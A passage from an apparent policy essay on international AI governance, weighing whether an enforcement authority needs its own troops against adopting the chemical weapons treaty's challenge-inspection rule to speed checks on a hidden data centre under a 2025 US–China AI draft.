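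The second view correctly describes what happens without a common force, but giving the authority troops would not be enough to change it. If the authority had to wait for the Security Council, so would its troops. It would act sooner only if it could also order an attack without the great powers' consent. The Soviet Union rejected a system without a veto in 1946, and the power to attack without that consent is also what people worried about a too-powerful authority have most reason to fear.

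Changing the rules for inspections would be a more modest way to save time. Under the chemical weapons treaty, one state can demand an inspection of another at twelve hours' notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. States have been reluctant to demand such inspections. Under the 2025 AI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection by withholding consent. Adopting the chemical weapons rule could save days in the case of the hidden data centre without giving the authority soldiers, but both governments would have to accept inspections that they could not stop alone.
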